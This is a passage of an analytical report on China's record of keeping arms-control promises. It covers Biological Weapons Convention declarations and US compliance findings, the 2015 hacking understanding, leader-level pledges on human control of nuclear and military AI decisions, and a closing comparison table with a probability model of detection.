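China's missile exports were hard to judge because they included goods with both civilian and military uses. Biological research is even harder to judge, because scientists can use much the same microbes, equipment and skills to develop a vaccine or start work on a weapon, and can do either in an ordinary building that no satellite analyst would notice.

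China joined the BWC on 15 November 1984 and has sent the other members a yearly declaration about its biological activities since 1989. The United States believes that these declarations conceal an old weapons programme, and it has doubts about what Chinese military scientists are doing now. In 2005 it accused China of violating the convention, but it now speaks only of "concerns".

### What Article I forbids

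Article I of the BWC bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping microbes and toxins unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify the type and the quantity. Prophylactic purposes are those that prevent disease, such as making vaccines. The article also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents in war or for other hostile purposes.

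The BWC contains no list of forbidden germs, so whether an activity is lawful depends on its purpose. A laboratory may keep a little toxin to test an antidote, but a state may not keep a tonne of it without a peaceful use. Many cases are harder to judge, because an army that fears a toxin attack has good reason to study how dangerous a toxin is and how to detect it, and an army planning such an attack would want some of the same knowledge. Only the second army violates the BWC, even if their laboratories look identical.

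Article I does not mention research. A scientist who studies a toxin is not yet developing a weapon, but the treaty does not define where research ends and development begins. Governments therefore have a lot of room to disagree about early-stage work, which is the subject of much of the American complaint against China.

Article II requires members to destroy any biological weapons they have or convert the materials to peaceful use. Members also promise to consult one another about problems. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

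### What China declares each year

The yearly declarations, or confidence-building measures, began in 1987. Members expanded them in 1991 and trimmed them in 2011. They are politically binding, so a state that files nothing breaks a promise but not a law. The six current forms cover these subjects:

- **Form A:** laboratories with the highest level of biological containment, and national biological defence research, including its sites and funding.
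- **Form B:** unusual outbreaks of disease.
- **Form C:** policies on publishing biological research.
- **Form E:** laws and regulations that put the treaty into effect.
- **Form F:** offensive and defensive biological programmes since 1 January 1946.
- **Form G:** plants that make vaccines for people.

Members dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, in 2011. Form F matters most for China. It covers the period since 1946, so a government must declare an offensive programme even if it ended the programme before joining the treaty and so broke no rule.

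A small UN office in Geneva collects and circulates the returns without checking them. Each government decides whether to make its return public. China's appear to be open only to other member governments, so independent analysts depend largely on the State Department to learn what is missing from them. The department is fairly reliable on this narrow point because nearly 190 governments, including friends of China, can check its claims against the returns.

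Many members do much less than China. About two in five filed no return in 2024. Just over 110 of the treaty's 186 members did file, according to the U.S. State Department (2025), and that was more than in earlier years.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) that China has filed declarations every year since 1989, and the United States agrees. The ministry says the declarations cover disease outbreaks, high-containment laboratories, legislation, defence research, publications and vaccine plants. Its list doesn't mention past programmes, the subject of the oldest American complaint, but it ends with "etc.", so the omission may only be for brevity.

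The ministry also cites Chinese law. A 2001 amendment made it a crime to illegally make, trade or store dangerous pathogens, and a biosecurity law in force since April 2021 bans the development and possession of biological weapons. As with the missile export regulations of 2002, the texts are public, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they bind military laboratories in practice.

### The alleged past programme

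China maintains that it has never had an active biological weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Biological Overview* quotes China's delegation telling a 1991 review conference of the BWC that China "pursues a policy of not developing, producing or stockpiling" biological weapons. That statement describes policy in 1991, so it would have been true even if China had abandoned a programme shortly before.

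The State Department assesses that China had an offensive programme from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s. The department's 2022 report dated the programme's end to 1987, according to The Washington Times (2022), a conservative American newspaper. The department also writes that China "reportedly" turned ricin, botulinum toxins and the bacteria behind anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia into weapons. The word "reportedly" suggests that the department is less sure about these details than about the programme as a whole.

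The dates matter legally because China had no duty under the BWC before November 1984. If it ended the programme by then and got rid of the weapons, it never broke the ban, and its only failing was leaving the programme out of Form F. If the work went on until 1987, China violated Article I for more than two years.

American officials have changed their account of China's conduct. In 2005 the State Department cited "indications" of an offensive programme before China joined the convention, and said separately that China still had "some elements of an offensive BW capability in violation of its BWC obligations" (BW stands for biological weapons or warfare). It now says the programme lasted until at least the late 1980s. Outsiders can't tell whether the change reflects new intelligence or a new description of the old intelligence.

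The State Department's 2025 compliance report contains the most specific public charge. It says historical information "suggests" that China produced biological weapons at two facilities, in Beijing and Lingbao, before "signing the BWC in 1972". That date is a mistake. The treaty opened for signature in 1972, but China joined in 1984, as the same paragraph of the report states. It is unclear whether the production is supposed to have stopped before 1972 or before 1984, but either way it took place before the treaty bound China. If the charge is true, China's declarations are false, because China has never listed either site, but the production would not show that China broke the ban.

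A secret Chinese programme in those decades would not be surprising, because the United States had an offensive programme until 1969, the Soviet Union had a larger one, and Japan had used biological weapons against China during the Second World War. But having a motive doesn't show that China had a programme, and the United States has published almost none of the intelligence behind its assessment.

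China declared a past chemical weapons programme when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and international inspectors then checked the declaration. It has not declared a biological weapons programme. This record is consistent with two explanations. China may tell the truth when it expects inspectors, or it may have had a chemical programme to declare and no biological one.

Even if the programme existed, Beijing would have little incentive to admit it now, because it would have to concede that it had filed false returns for decades. Russia's experience would also discourage an admission. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme in 1992, but Washington still accuses Moscow of describing it incompletely and of continuing the work.

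### How the American wording has changed

The State Department first raised questions about China's compliance in its 1993 report, and in 2005 it found a violation. Recent editions of the report contain only "concerns", without a determination that China is in violation.

Small changes in the wording since 2020 show how Washington's suspicions have developed:

| Edition | How the State Department described China's activities | Conclusion on Article I |
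|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "potential dual-use applications" | raises concerns |
| 2021 | "dual-use applications" | raises concerns |
| 2022 | "continued to engage in activities with dual-use applications" | raises concerns |
| 2024 | "potential BW applications, including possible development of toxins for military purposes" | raises concerns |
| 2025 | "research of toxins for potential military purposes" | raises concerns |

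The quotations for 2020 and 2021 appear in The Washington Times (2020) and in the Indian newspaper The Statesman. The later ones appear in the newspaper's 2022 article and in the reports themselves. For 2023, *China firmly opposes US' accusations against China in arms control report* (2023), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives only a paraphrase, "sensitive biological activities".

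Much of biology is "dual-use", meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. By 2021 the State Department had dropped the word "potential" when describing China's dual-use work, so it no longer said only that the work might have a military use. In 2022 it pointed to papers by Chinese military medical institutions on identifying and testing toxins, according to the Heritage Foundation's *China's Secretive Work in Biotechnology*.

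The U.S. State Department (2024) used stronger language in the 2024 edition, referring to possible "development" of toxins, which Article I bans when the purpose isn't peaceful. It also complained that Chinese military institutes were studying marine toxins and that China had left this work out of its returns. Washington had not raised that concern publicly before, although an American official said the government had known about the research for years, according to The Washington Times (2024). The new wording therefore doesn't prove that China had started new work.

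In 2025 the finding became milder. The department wrote that China had "previously" engaged in the activities, and replaced "possible development" with "research", a word that Article I doesn't contain. But elsewhere in the same report it wrote that Chinese military medical institutions had carried out toxin "research and development" in 2024. The department may have meant to soften the charge, or it may have been careless.

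Leaving research out of a declaration does not necessarily make the declaration false. Form A covers biological defence programmes, and China could say that its military doctors' work on toxins is medical and so falls outside the form. Armies do run hospitals, and some toxins have medical uses. However, China doesn't seem to have made this argument in public, and a government that wanted to build confidence could list the work anyway.

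The 2025 edition was also the first to mention AI in connection with Chinese biology. The State Department wrote that China "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI tools to advance work related to biological weapons. This is a modest judgment about capability, since many countries can use publicly available tools. The Washington Times (2025) nevertheless reported that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort", which the department had not said.

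The department makes much stronger claims about other countries. It states that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and are "in violation" of the treaty, and that Iran "has not abandoned its intention" to develop biological agents for offensive purposes. It does not claim that China has an offensive programme today or intends to develop such agents. The United States defines a programme as an effort that a country's leaders have approved. An administration with solid proof of a Chinese programme would have had good reasons to say so at several points since 2020. None has, which suggests that the government has no such proof, or none that it is willing to reveal.

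The State Department does not appear to have published a 2026 edition, although the previous five came out in April. The 2025 wording is therefore the latest public American position, and it covers China's conduct only through 2024.

The United States could request a short-notice inspection of China's toxin work under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has not done so. The treaty covers toxins because they are poisonous chemicals, though living things make them, and it lets any member request such an inspection of a suspect site. No member is known to have requested one. The United States did raise China's interest in toxins and in drugs that could serve as weapons at a conference of the treaty's members in November 2024. It may not have requested an inspection because it fears that inspectors would find nothing conclusive, or that China would ask to inspect American laboratories in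 return.

### Missed meetings and Chinese replies

American and Chinese officials used to discuss these suspicions face to face. In 2020 they planned to meet by video because of the pandemic, but the Chinese side did not appear and blamed unspecified technical problems. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Beijing had not refused such a meeting in the previous four years. It refused again in 2021, and another meeting fell through in early 2022.

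Three missed video calls in a row look deliberate. American politicians were then accusing a Chinese laboratory of causing the pandemic, so Chinese officials may have expected an ambush. The refusals are evidence that Beijing was unwilling to explain itself, which the BWC's promise of consultation is meant to prevent, but they are not evidence of a weapons programme. The two governments did discuss compliance in Washington in November 2023, but the State Department mentions no further bilateral meeting on China's biological work in the 2025 report.

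Beijing's public replies have mostly been denials. After the 2023 report, the Chinese foreign ministry rejected what it called American smears and told Washington to answer international concerns about its own compliance. China's embassy in Washington also denied the toxin charge in 2024. Neither reply explained what the military institutes were doing.

Chinese officials often respond to questions about China's compliance by pointing to American laboratories, especially the army's biodefence centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland and Pentagon-supported laboratories in former Soviet states. Washington says that its work abroad helps other countries to secure dangerous pathogens. In October 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate "military biological activities in Ukraine". According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, every member except Russia and China rejected the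 Russian evidence as unconvincing. By backing Russia's claim, Beijing damaged its own credibility as a judge of compliance.

The Chinese complaint still has some merit. The purpose test applies to American biodefence as much as to Chinese, and foreigners cannot see into every American laboratory either. In 2001 American journalists revealed secret biodefence projects that Washington had left out of its returns. But Washington now publishes its returns, so independent experts can compare them with budgets and scientific papers, which they can't do with China's.

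### How much China's support for inspections costs it

Beijing's better answer to charges of secrecy is that it wants inspections and the United States blocked them. BWC members spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a legally binding protocol that would have included declarations and laboratory visits. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft and ended the talks. It argued that the inspections would not catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. China's foreign ministry says it "regretted" the failure.

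The American objection had some merit. An inspector can count fermentation tanks and read laboratory records, but can't see what a state intends to do with the results. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* notes that the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme after ratifying the BWC. Iraq also hid a programme, which UN inspectors uncovered only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and had to accept unusually intrusive searches. Still, ordinary inspections would make cheating harder, because a state would have to keep its weapons work out of declared laboratories or prepare a convincing cover story for every visit.

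Since 2001 China has continued to call for a legally binding protocol with verification, including in a joint statement with Russia that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. For a long time, American opposition to a protocol meant that China could take this position with little risk of having to submit to verification. Russia's signature doesn't add much credibility, since Washington accuses Russia of running an offensive biological weapons programme.

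China's support for verification now commits it to a little more than it used to. In December 2022 the BWC's members, including the United States, set up a working group in Geneva to consider ways of strengthening the treaty, including "possible legally-binding measures". China has given the group a paper arguing that a verification mechanism is the most effective way to ensure compliance. According to the ministry's summary, the paper calls for "substantive discussions" to prepare for new negotiations. The summary does not specify which sites inspectors could enter, at what notice, or whether military institutes would be included. Those details would determine how much China would have to give up under an inspection system.

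After its August 2026 session, the working group had one session left, with five negotiating days, to finish recommendations for a review conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegations made progress on a body to review new science but remained far apart on controls over the transfer of biological materials and technology. Some governments want easier access for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to refuse exports. China has promoted "peaceful uses" at the UN for years, so it may want looser export controls in return for a wider deal. At the UN in September 2025, President Trump announced a US proposal to use AI to help uphold the ban.

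The best reason to take China's support for a protocol seriously is that it has accepted hundreds of chemical inspections, though under a finished treaty that bound the United States equally. It has not been as open in biology, even where it could act without American consent. It could publish its returns, or invite foreign experts to a military laboratory, as Germany did in Munich in 2016. Until Beijing does one of these, its support looks sincere enough as a diplomatic position but is little evidence of what it would let inspectors see.

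### Filing, completeness and the ban itself

China has kept its promise to file annual declarations. It missed the first two years of the system but has filed every year since 1989, and other members would have noticed a gap. This deserves some credit, because many governments don't file. But filing is the easiest part of the commitment, since a state can file on time and still leave out whatever it wants to hide.

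Public evidence is not enough to establish whether China's returns are complete. If the State Department is right about the old programme, China's answer on Form F has been false for more than thirty years under any reading of the form. The claim that the programme existed is plausible but rests on secret intelligence. The omission of the marine toxin research is better established, because other governments can check the returns. However, whether China had to declare that research depends on whether it was for defence or for medicine, and only China can say.

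Outsiders cannot know whether China has kept the convention's ban. If the American claim about the years from 1984 to 1987 is true, China clearly breached it then. About the present, the United States says only that some Chinese research "raises concerns", although it has the most intelligence of any government and a strong motive to accuse China. This is weak evidence in China's favour, because the Soviet Union hid a far larger effort for years while it belonged to the same treaty. Better satellites would not settle the question, because outsiders would need documents, or a scientist willing to talk, to learn what the research was for.

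## Promises between leaders on hacking and military AI

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may disagree about what it requires, but they share one text. A promise between two presidents is often just a sentence or two in each government's own account of a meeting. A pledge on AI and biological weapons would probably take this form. Its closest precedents are Xi's understandings with Barack Obama on commercial hacking in 2015, with Joe Biden on nuclear weapons in 2024 and, reportedly, with Trump on military AI in 2026.

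### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant traced a large hacking campaign to a unit of the Chinese army, and in May 2014 American prosecutors charged five of its officers. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let him freeze the assets of foreign hackers and of companies that profited from their thefts. Shortly before Xi's state visit that September, American newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's security chief, to Washington to negotiate.

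On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets. The promise covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Both governments included it in their published lists of the visit's results. They also agreed to hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline, but they did not agree to inspections.

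The promise does not cover ordinary spying. Hackers had recently stolen the records of about 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, and American officials blamed China. Neither a theft like that nor stealing a fighter's design for the Chinese air force would have broken the promise. Many engine makers supply both airlines and air forces, so even when investigators can show what hackers took, they may be unable to show whether it was for commercial or military use. The word "knowingly" also lets a government say that its leaders did not know, the defence Beijing used over the ring magnets sold to Pakistan.

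### FireEye's count of intrusions

The best-known evidence on what happened next is *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the American security company FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant. FireEye reviewed 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. It identified 262 break-ins by these groups to organisations' networks since early 2013, 182 in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

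Intrusions fell by about 90 per cent in two years, according to Reuters' report on the study. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents made their deal, so the deal can't have started it. Hacking continued after the deal. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

The threat of sanctions is one plausible reason for the fall. Reuters reported that the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, just before Xi's visit, when Beijing had most to lose from a public quarrel. The indictment of the five officers may also have contributed, since the decline began at about the same time. If American pressure caused the fall, the understanding may have recorded a decision that Chinese leaders had already made.

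Xi was also reorganising the army at the time. He was fighting corruption among its officers, and some of its hackers apparently sold their skills on the side. At the end of 2015 he put much of the army's hacking under a new Strategic Support Force. The change of command and the loss of private income may well have reduced the army's hacking, regardless of Xi's pledge. Much of the later commercial hacking that American prosecutors described was done by the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and its contractors. This suggests that some of the hacking moved from soldiers to more careful civilians.

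Hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, mainly on its clients' networks and in its own investigations. If hackers broke into 100 companies one year and 50 the next, but switched to methods that were harder to detect, FireEye might find 60 intrusions in the first year and only 6 in the second. Its count would fall by 90 per cent, although the hacking had only halved.

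These explanations are compatible, and nobody outside China can say how much each contributed. FireEye itself pointed to the military reforms and American pressure as well as the understanding. A fall this large was probably at least partly real, because if the intrusions had continued without FireEye seeing them, other defenders would have noticed some. But in October 2015 CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to enter seven American technology and drug companies since the deal, starting the day after the announcement. Some of these hackers may not yet have received new orders. CrowdStrike also blocked the attempts, so it could not be sure what the hackers were after.

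### The later indictments

American prosecutors later alleged thefts that continued after September 2015. In November 2017 they charged three men from Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking several firms. The men allegedly took files on a commercial satellite-navigation product from one of those firms, Trimble, in December 2015 and early 2016. Prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government in the indictment, though independent researchers had already linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security.

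A stronger charge followed in December 2018, when prosecutors accused two men of working with the ministry's Tianjin bureau to break into companies that run computer systems for other businesses, which gave the hackers a way into the customers' networks. The campaign allegedly lasted until 2018. American officials said it violated the 2015 commitment, and Britain and other allies also blamed China. Further indictments in 2020 and 2021 accused hackers working with provincial branches of the ministry of targeting Ebola research and companies developing Covid-19 vaccines, among much else.

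An indictment is only an accusation, and these defendants are out of reach in China, so no court has tested the evidence. The Trump administration was also using intellectual property theft to justify tariffs on Chinese goods. But the charges name individuals, dates and victims, and several governments and private security companies reached similar conclusions. The charges have broader support than the American claims about missiles or toxins, because hacked companies hold their own evidence. In a related case, a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of the ministry extradited from Belgium, of plotting to steal aircraft-engine secrets. Xu worked mainly by recruiting engineers, however, and the 2015 promise covers only theft by hacking.

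Beijing denied the charges and called China a victim of hacking, especially by the United States. The promise's wording would also have let Beijing argue that the thefts served national security and so were not covered, but it did not make that argument. The dispute is therefore about whether China did what it was accused of.

Outsiders can't know whether China kept the understanding for the first year, though the evidence points to real restraint. The Chinese state probably broke it from about 2016. Some of the thefts may have had a military purpose, but it is hard to believe all of them did. Washington did get a period with less commercial hacking, while it was credibly threatening sanctions.

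### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it in a "prudent and responsible" way. The United States, Britain and France had already committed to human control of nuclear decisions, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

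The two governments published separate accounts instead of a joint statement. The sentence on nuclear weapons is nearly the same in both, though the accounts otherwise differ a good deal. Beijing's lists four "red lines" that Xi said the United States must not challenge, including Taiwan, and Washington's omits them. The matching sentence is therefore good evidence that officials had negotiated it, and neither government can plausibly say that the other invented it.

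The sentence is still loose, because it affirms a need rather than making a stronger promise to act, and neither government defined "human control". The term covers a leader who studies the evidence before deciding to fire, but formally it also covers one who has two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation. China's apparent move towards launch on warning makes the second situation more likely. The sentence also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so it does not restrict AI in the warning systems that would alert a leader to an attack or in software that suggests how to respond.

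Neither side can observe much of how the other uses AI in nuclear command. A satellite can photograph a launcher but not the software in a command post, and a launch ordered by a machine would look the same from outside as one ordered by a person. China has somewhat more information, because American policy documents are public. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, for example, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. Beijing publishes nothing as specific, so American analysts have to rely on Chinese military writings, secret intelligence and guesses about what Xi would want.

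Outsiders cannot know whether China is keeping the 2024 understanding, but it probably is. Xi has purged commanders of his missile force and would hardly trust a computer with a decision he won't leave to generals. Because he would probably act the same way without the understanding, it is weak evidence of whether Beijing would keep a promise that required it to give something up.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

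Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a limit to military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the limit in more than one way. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

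These would be different promises. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first but not the second, because an attack on one truck is not a major operation. A general who ordered an offensive and left every later choice to software would probably satisfy the second. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

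Trump's own account was vaguer. He told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have at least minimal safeguards, according to HuffPost Greece, which credits Reuters. When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions.

In China's official account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries the same sentence in English. It doesn't mention military decisions.

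The Chinese text also presents this as Xi's view of what the two countries should do. It does record one agreement, to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", so its drafters could have presented this as an agreement too. Trump mentions "super intelligence" in the text only as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. Xi had already called for keeping human control over AI on 24 September, in talks at the White House, according to Xinhua's account.

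The White House had not issued its own account on the day of the meeting, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan*. The written Chinese account leaves out the promise, and the American account that includes it is a television interview. Beijing doesn't appear to have confirmed or denied what Bessent said.

Bessent may well be right. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the lead American official on relations with China, and he was on the trip. His claim also fits Beijing's public statements. Earlier in 2026, Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, said that weapon systems "must be put under human control", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. He was criticising the American military at the time, and he objected to AI affecting war decisions "excessively", which would still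 allow it considerable influence.

Bessent also had a reason to play up a vague exchange. The trip produced "few tangible victories", according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, and he called the agreement one of its major achievements. The public accounts don't show whether Xi agreed to a specific limit on military AI or repeated his usual sentence and heard no objection.

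### The three-leader declaration on nuclear war

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin did put some promises in writing. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four short points and does not mention AI. The leaders commit to reforming the United Nations, plan to increase supplies of refined fuel, and warn international courts not to abuse their jurisdiction. In the last point, they reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and say their countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

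China and Russia released the text first. The White House published its own copy, *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), less than three hours after Xinhua's. All three governments have thus publicly accepted the declaration, and none can later deny having agreed to it.

The leaders accepted a modest commitment. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the sentence on nuclear war goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. China had already endorsed it in January 2022, in a joint statement with the other four recognised nuclear powers. It is a statement of belief, so a government could build any number of warheads without contradicting it. It also doesn't include China's promise of no first use, although Beijing has for decades wanted the other nuclear powers to adopt that promise.

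The promised dialogue is easier to check, because outsiders will see whether the three governments meet. But the declaration sets no deadline or format for the talks, as Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes, so a long delay would not clearly break it either.

### When only one side records a promise

The first of the four questions, what exactly China promised, cannot be answered for the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, so nobody can say whether China has kept it, however good the intelligence on Chinese weapons becomes. The 2015 understanding on hacking had loopholes, but American officials could compare a theft with a sentence Beijing had published and accuse China of breaking its word.

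Publication also gives Beijing more reason to keep a promise. Beijing loses some face if it contradicts a text its own foreign ministry issued, but almost none if it contradicts Bessent's memory of a conversation. Chinese officers and weapons companies can also learn from a published text what their leaders expect of them. Xi could give the same instruction in secret, but then Washington would not know he had.

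American officials have relied on unwritten Chinese promises before. Deng's private assurance to Carlucci in 1988 and Baker's oral agreement in 1991 both led to long arguments about which missiles China had meant. Beijing later confirmed the 1991 agreement in a letter, but the letter was secret, so the public could not use it to judge the disputes.

Private promises have some advantages. A leader may accept a limit in conversation that he could not defend in front of his generals, and officials can test an idea before committing themselves to it. Bessent's account could be the start of a written agreement. American officials could find out with fairly little effort by asking Beijing to publish one sentence on military decisions in the action plan the two presidents have already agreed to write. If Beijing accepted, the two governments would at least be arguing about the same words. If it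 refused, that would suggest Xi had agreed to less than Bessent said.

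## When Beijing has kept uninspected promises, and how far the evidence can show it

The Shenzhen understanding is the vaguest promise examined so far, and the others differ widely in wording, cost and visibility. The table below compares them. Its entries for cost and detection are rough judgements, and "reward" means a specific benefit another government gave, or a penalty it withheld, in return.

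| Promise | Clarity of text | Cost of keeping it | Reward offered | Who performs the act | Chance of detection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No first use of nuclear weapons (1964) | High | Low in peacetime, perhaps very high in war | None | Top leaders | Certain | Kept so far |
| No biological weapons (1984) | High on weapons, low on research | Unknown | None | Military institutes | Very low | Cannot be known |
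| Yearly biological declarations: filing them (since 1989) | High | Very low | None | Officials | Certain | Kept |
| Yearly biological declarations: leaving nothing out | Moderate | Moderate | None | Officials, army | Low | Cannot be known |
| No M-9 missiles for Syria (1991–92) | Low | High | Sanctions lifted | Leaders, state companies | High | Kept |
| No M-11 missiles for Pakistan (1991–92) | Low | High | Sanctions lifted | Leaders, state companies | High | Kept on Beijing's reading but not Washington's |
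| No missile parts (1991–92) | Low | Moderate | Sanctions lifted | Companies | Moderate | Kept on Beijing's reading but not Washington's |
| No complete missiles for anyone (1994) | High | Moderate | Sanctions lifted | Leaders, state companies | High | Kept until 2002, doubtful since |
| No large nuclear tests (1996) | High | High | None | Leaders, weapons laboratories | Very high | Kept |
| No very small nuclear tests (1996) | Fairly high | Moderate | None | Leaders, weapons laboratories | Low | Cannot be known |
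| No more C-802 missiles for Iran (1997) | High | High | A successful summit | Leaders, state companies | High | Apparently kept |
| No help with Indian or Pakistani nuclear missiles (1998) | High | Moderate | Clinton's words on Taiwan | Companies | Moderate | Probably broken |
| No help with anyone's nuclear missiles (2000) | Fairly high | Moderate | Sanctions lifted, satellite business | Companies | Moderate | At best kept on Beijing's reading |
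| No commercial hacking (2015) | Fairly high | High | Sanctions held back | Army, intelligence service, contractors | Fairly high | Probably broken from about 2016 |
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Low | Very low | None | Leaders, army | Very low | Cannot be known |
| Humans in military AI decisions (2026) | No agreed text | Unknown | None known | Army | Very low | Cannot be judged |

China's record is best on promises about large, countable things such as missiles and big explosions. This is partly because a promise can't be counted as kept if nobody can observe compliance, however honest China is. But China did not always behave well even when others could detect what it did. American intelligence detected the M-11 missiles, and hacked companies had evidence on their own computers.

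The sixteen rows also provide much less evidence than sixteen independent cases would, because several of them concern the same Chinese missile industry and the same customer, Pakistan.

### Four explanations of the record

China's record only partly fits the idea that it keeps a promise only when it gives up little by doing so. The yearly biological declarations fit best, since filing them takes little more than some officials' time. The M-9 contract with Syria fits worst, because China gave up the sale even though it had already taken a down payment.

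A company could also profit from a sale while the rest of China carried the risk. A Chinese state company sold Pakistan's enrichment laboratory 5,000 ring magnets, worth about $70,000 according to a newspaper report that Kan cites. That sum is trivial for a country, but the sale nearly led to American sanctions on much larger business.

Medeiros thinks American pressure and inducements best explain the changes in China's export policy. He finds that some changes would probably not have happened without Washington, but that Washington only sped up a larger number. The C-802 halt of 1997 is the strongest case for his view, because no treaty or supplier group required it and Chinese leaders wanted a good summit. The pledge of November 2000 is the weakest, because Washington gave up a lot for it and reports of new shipments to Pakistan followed within months.

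That comparison is a little unfair to American policy. Washington offered incentives for promises that China did not want to make, and China's conduct might have been worse without them. But Medeiros also found that the bargaining led Chinese officials to see their missile promises as political favours, which they could withdraw if relations worsened or the United States sold more arms to Taiwan. He expected sanctions to lose force as China grew richer, though the 2015 threat of sanctions over hacking still seems to have had some effect for about a year.

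Other scholars emphasise international norms, which a government may absorb as its diplomats and scientists spend time in arms control bodies. In 1996 Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, thought it more likely that Chinese officials had only adjusted their tactics than that they had learned new ideas about security. In his 2008 book *Social States* he gave more weight to social influence, and argued that concern for China's image had helped persuade it to sign the test ban treaty.

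The halt to large nuclear tests is the strongest evidence that norms can restrain China, because it gave up something its weapons designers could use, without compensation. Tong Zhao, a Carnegie specialist, told the Los Angeles Times that a secret nuclear test would severely tarnish China's reputation as a responsible nuclear power. That damage matters only if China's leaders value the reputation. The evidence for norms is weakest on commercial hacking. China joined the other G20 governments in endorsing the rule against it in November 2015, but Chinese intelligence officers were apparently breaking the rule within a year or so.

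Medeiros's comparison of nuclear and missile exports also supports the argument about norms. Washington pressed hard on both, but China's record on nuclear exports improved much more than its record on missile exports. In the early 1980s China rejected the whole system for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but by 2001 was defending it. Few Chinese officials ever accepted that missiles were a special danger.

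A more suspicious explanation is that China signs to gain time or advantage. The pledge of November 2000 fits this well, because Beijing escaped sanctions at once and later claimed an exemption for old contracts. The test halt is the weakest evidence for it. The timing was convenient, since China began its moratorium the day after its last planned test, but a government playing for time would probably have found a reason to resume large tests over the next thirty years, especially once it was designing new warheads.

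None of these explanations covers every case. American pressure explains when China made its missile promises better than it explains whether China kept them. The promises that China kept despite a real sacrifice banned acts that needed approval from top leaders and that foreigners would probably have noticed. China kept its promises less well when companies or intelligence agencies could break them and the government could plausibly deny it. Because these features usually occur together, we cannot tell from the record which matters most.

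### What thirty clean years prove

Suppose an official thinks at the start that China is as likely as not to be cheating on a promise. If it cheats, it does so every year, and outsiders have the same chance *d* of catching it each year. They never raise a false alarm. After *n* years without a detection, the probability that China is cheating is:

$$P = \frac{(1-d)^n}{1+(1-d)^n}$$

The chance that a cheating state escapes detection for *n* years is $(1-d)^n$. The denominator is 1 because an honest state is certain to have a clean record.

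If the chance of detection is 1 per cent each year, a state that cheats has a 74 per cent chance of going undetected for 30 years. Thirty years without a detected violation would therefore lower an initial 50 per cent estimate of the probability of cheating only to about 43 per cent. If the yearly chance of detection is 5 per cent, the estimate falls to about 18 per cent, and if it is 20 per cent, the estimate falls to about 0.1 per cent.

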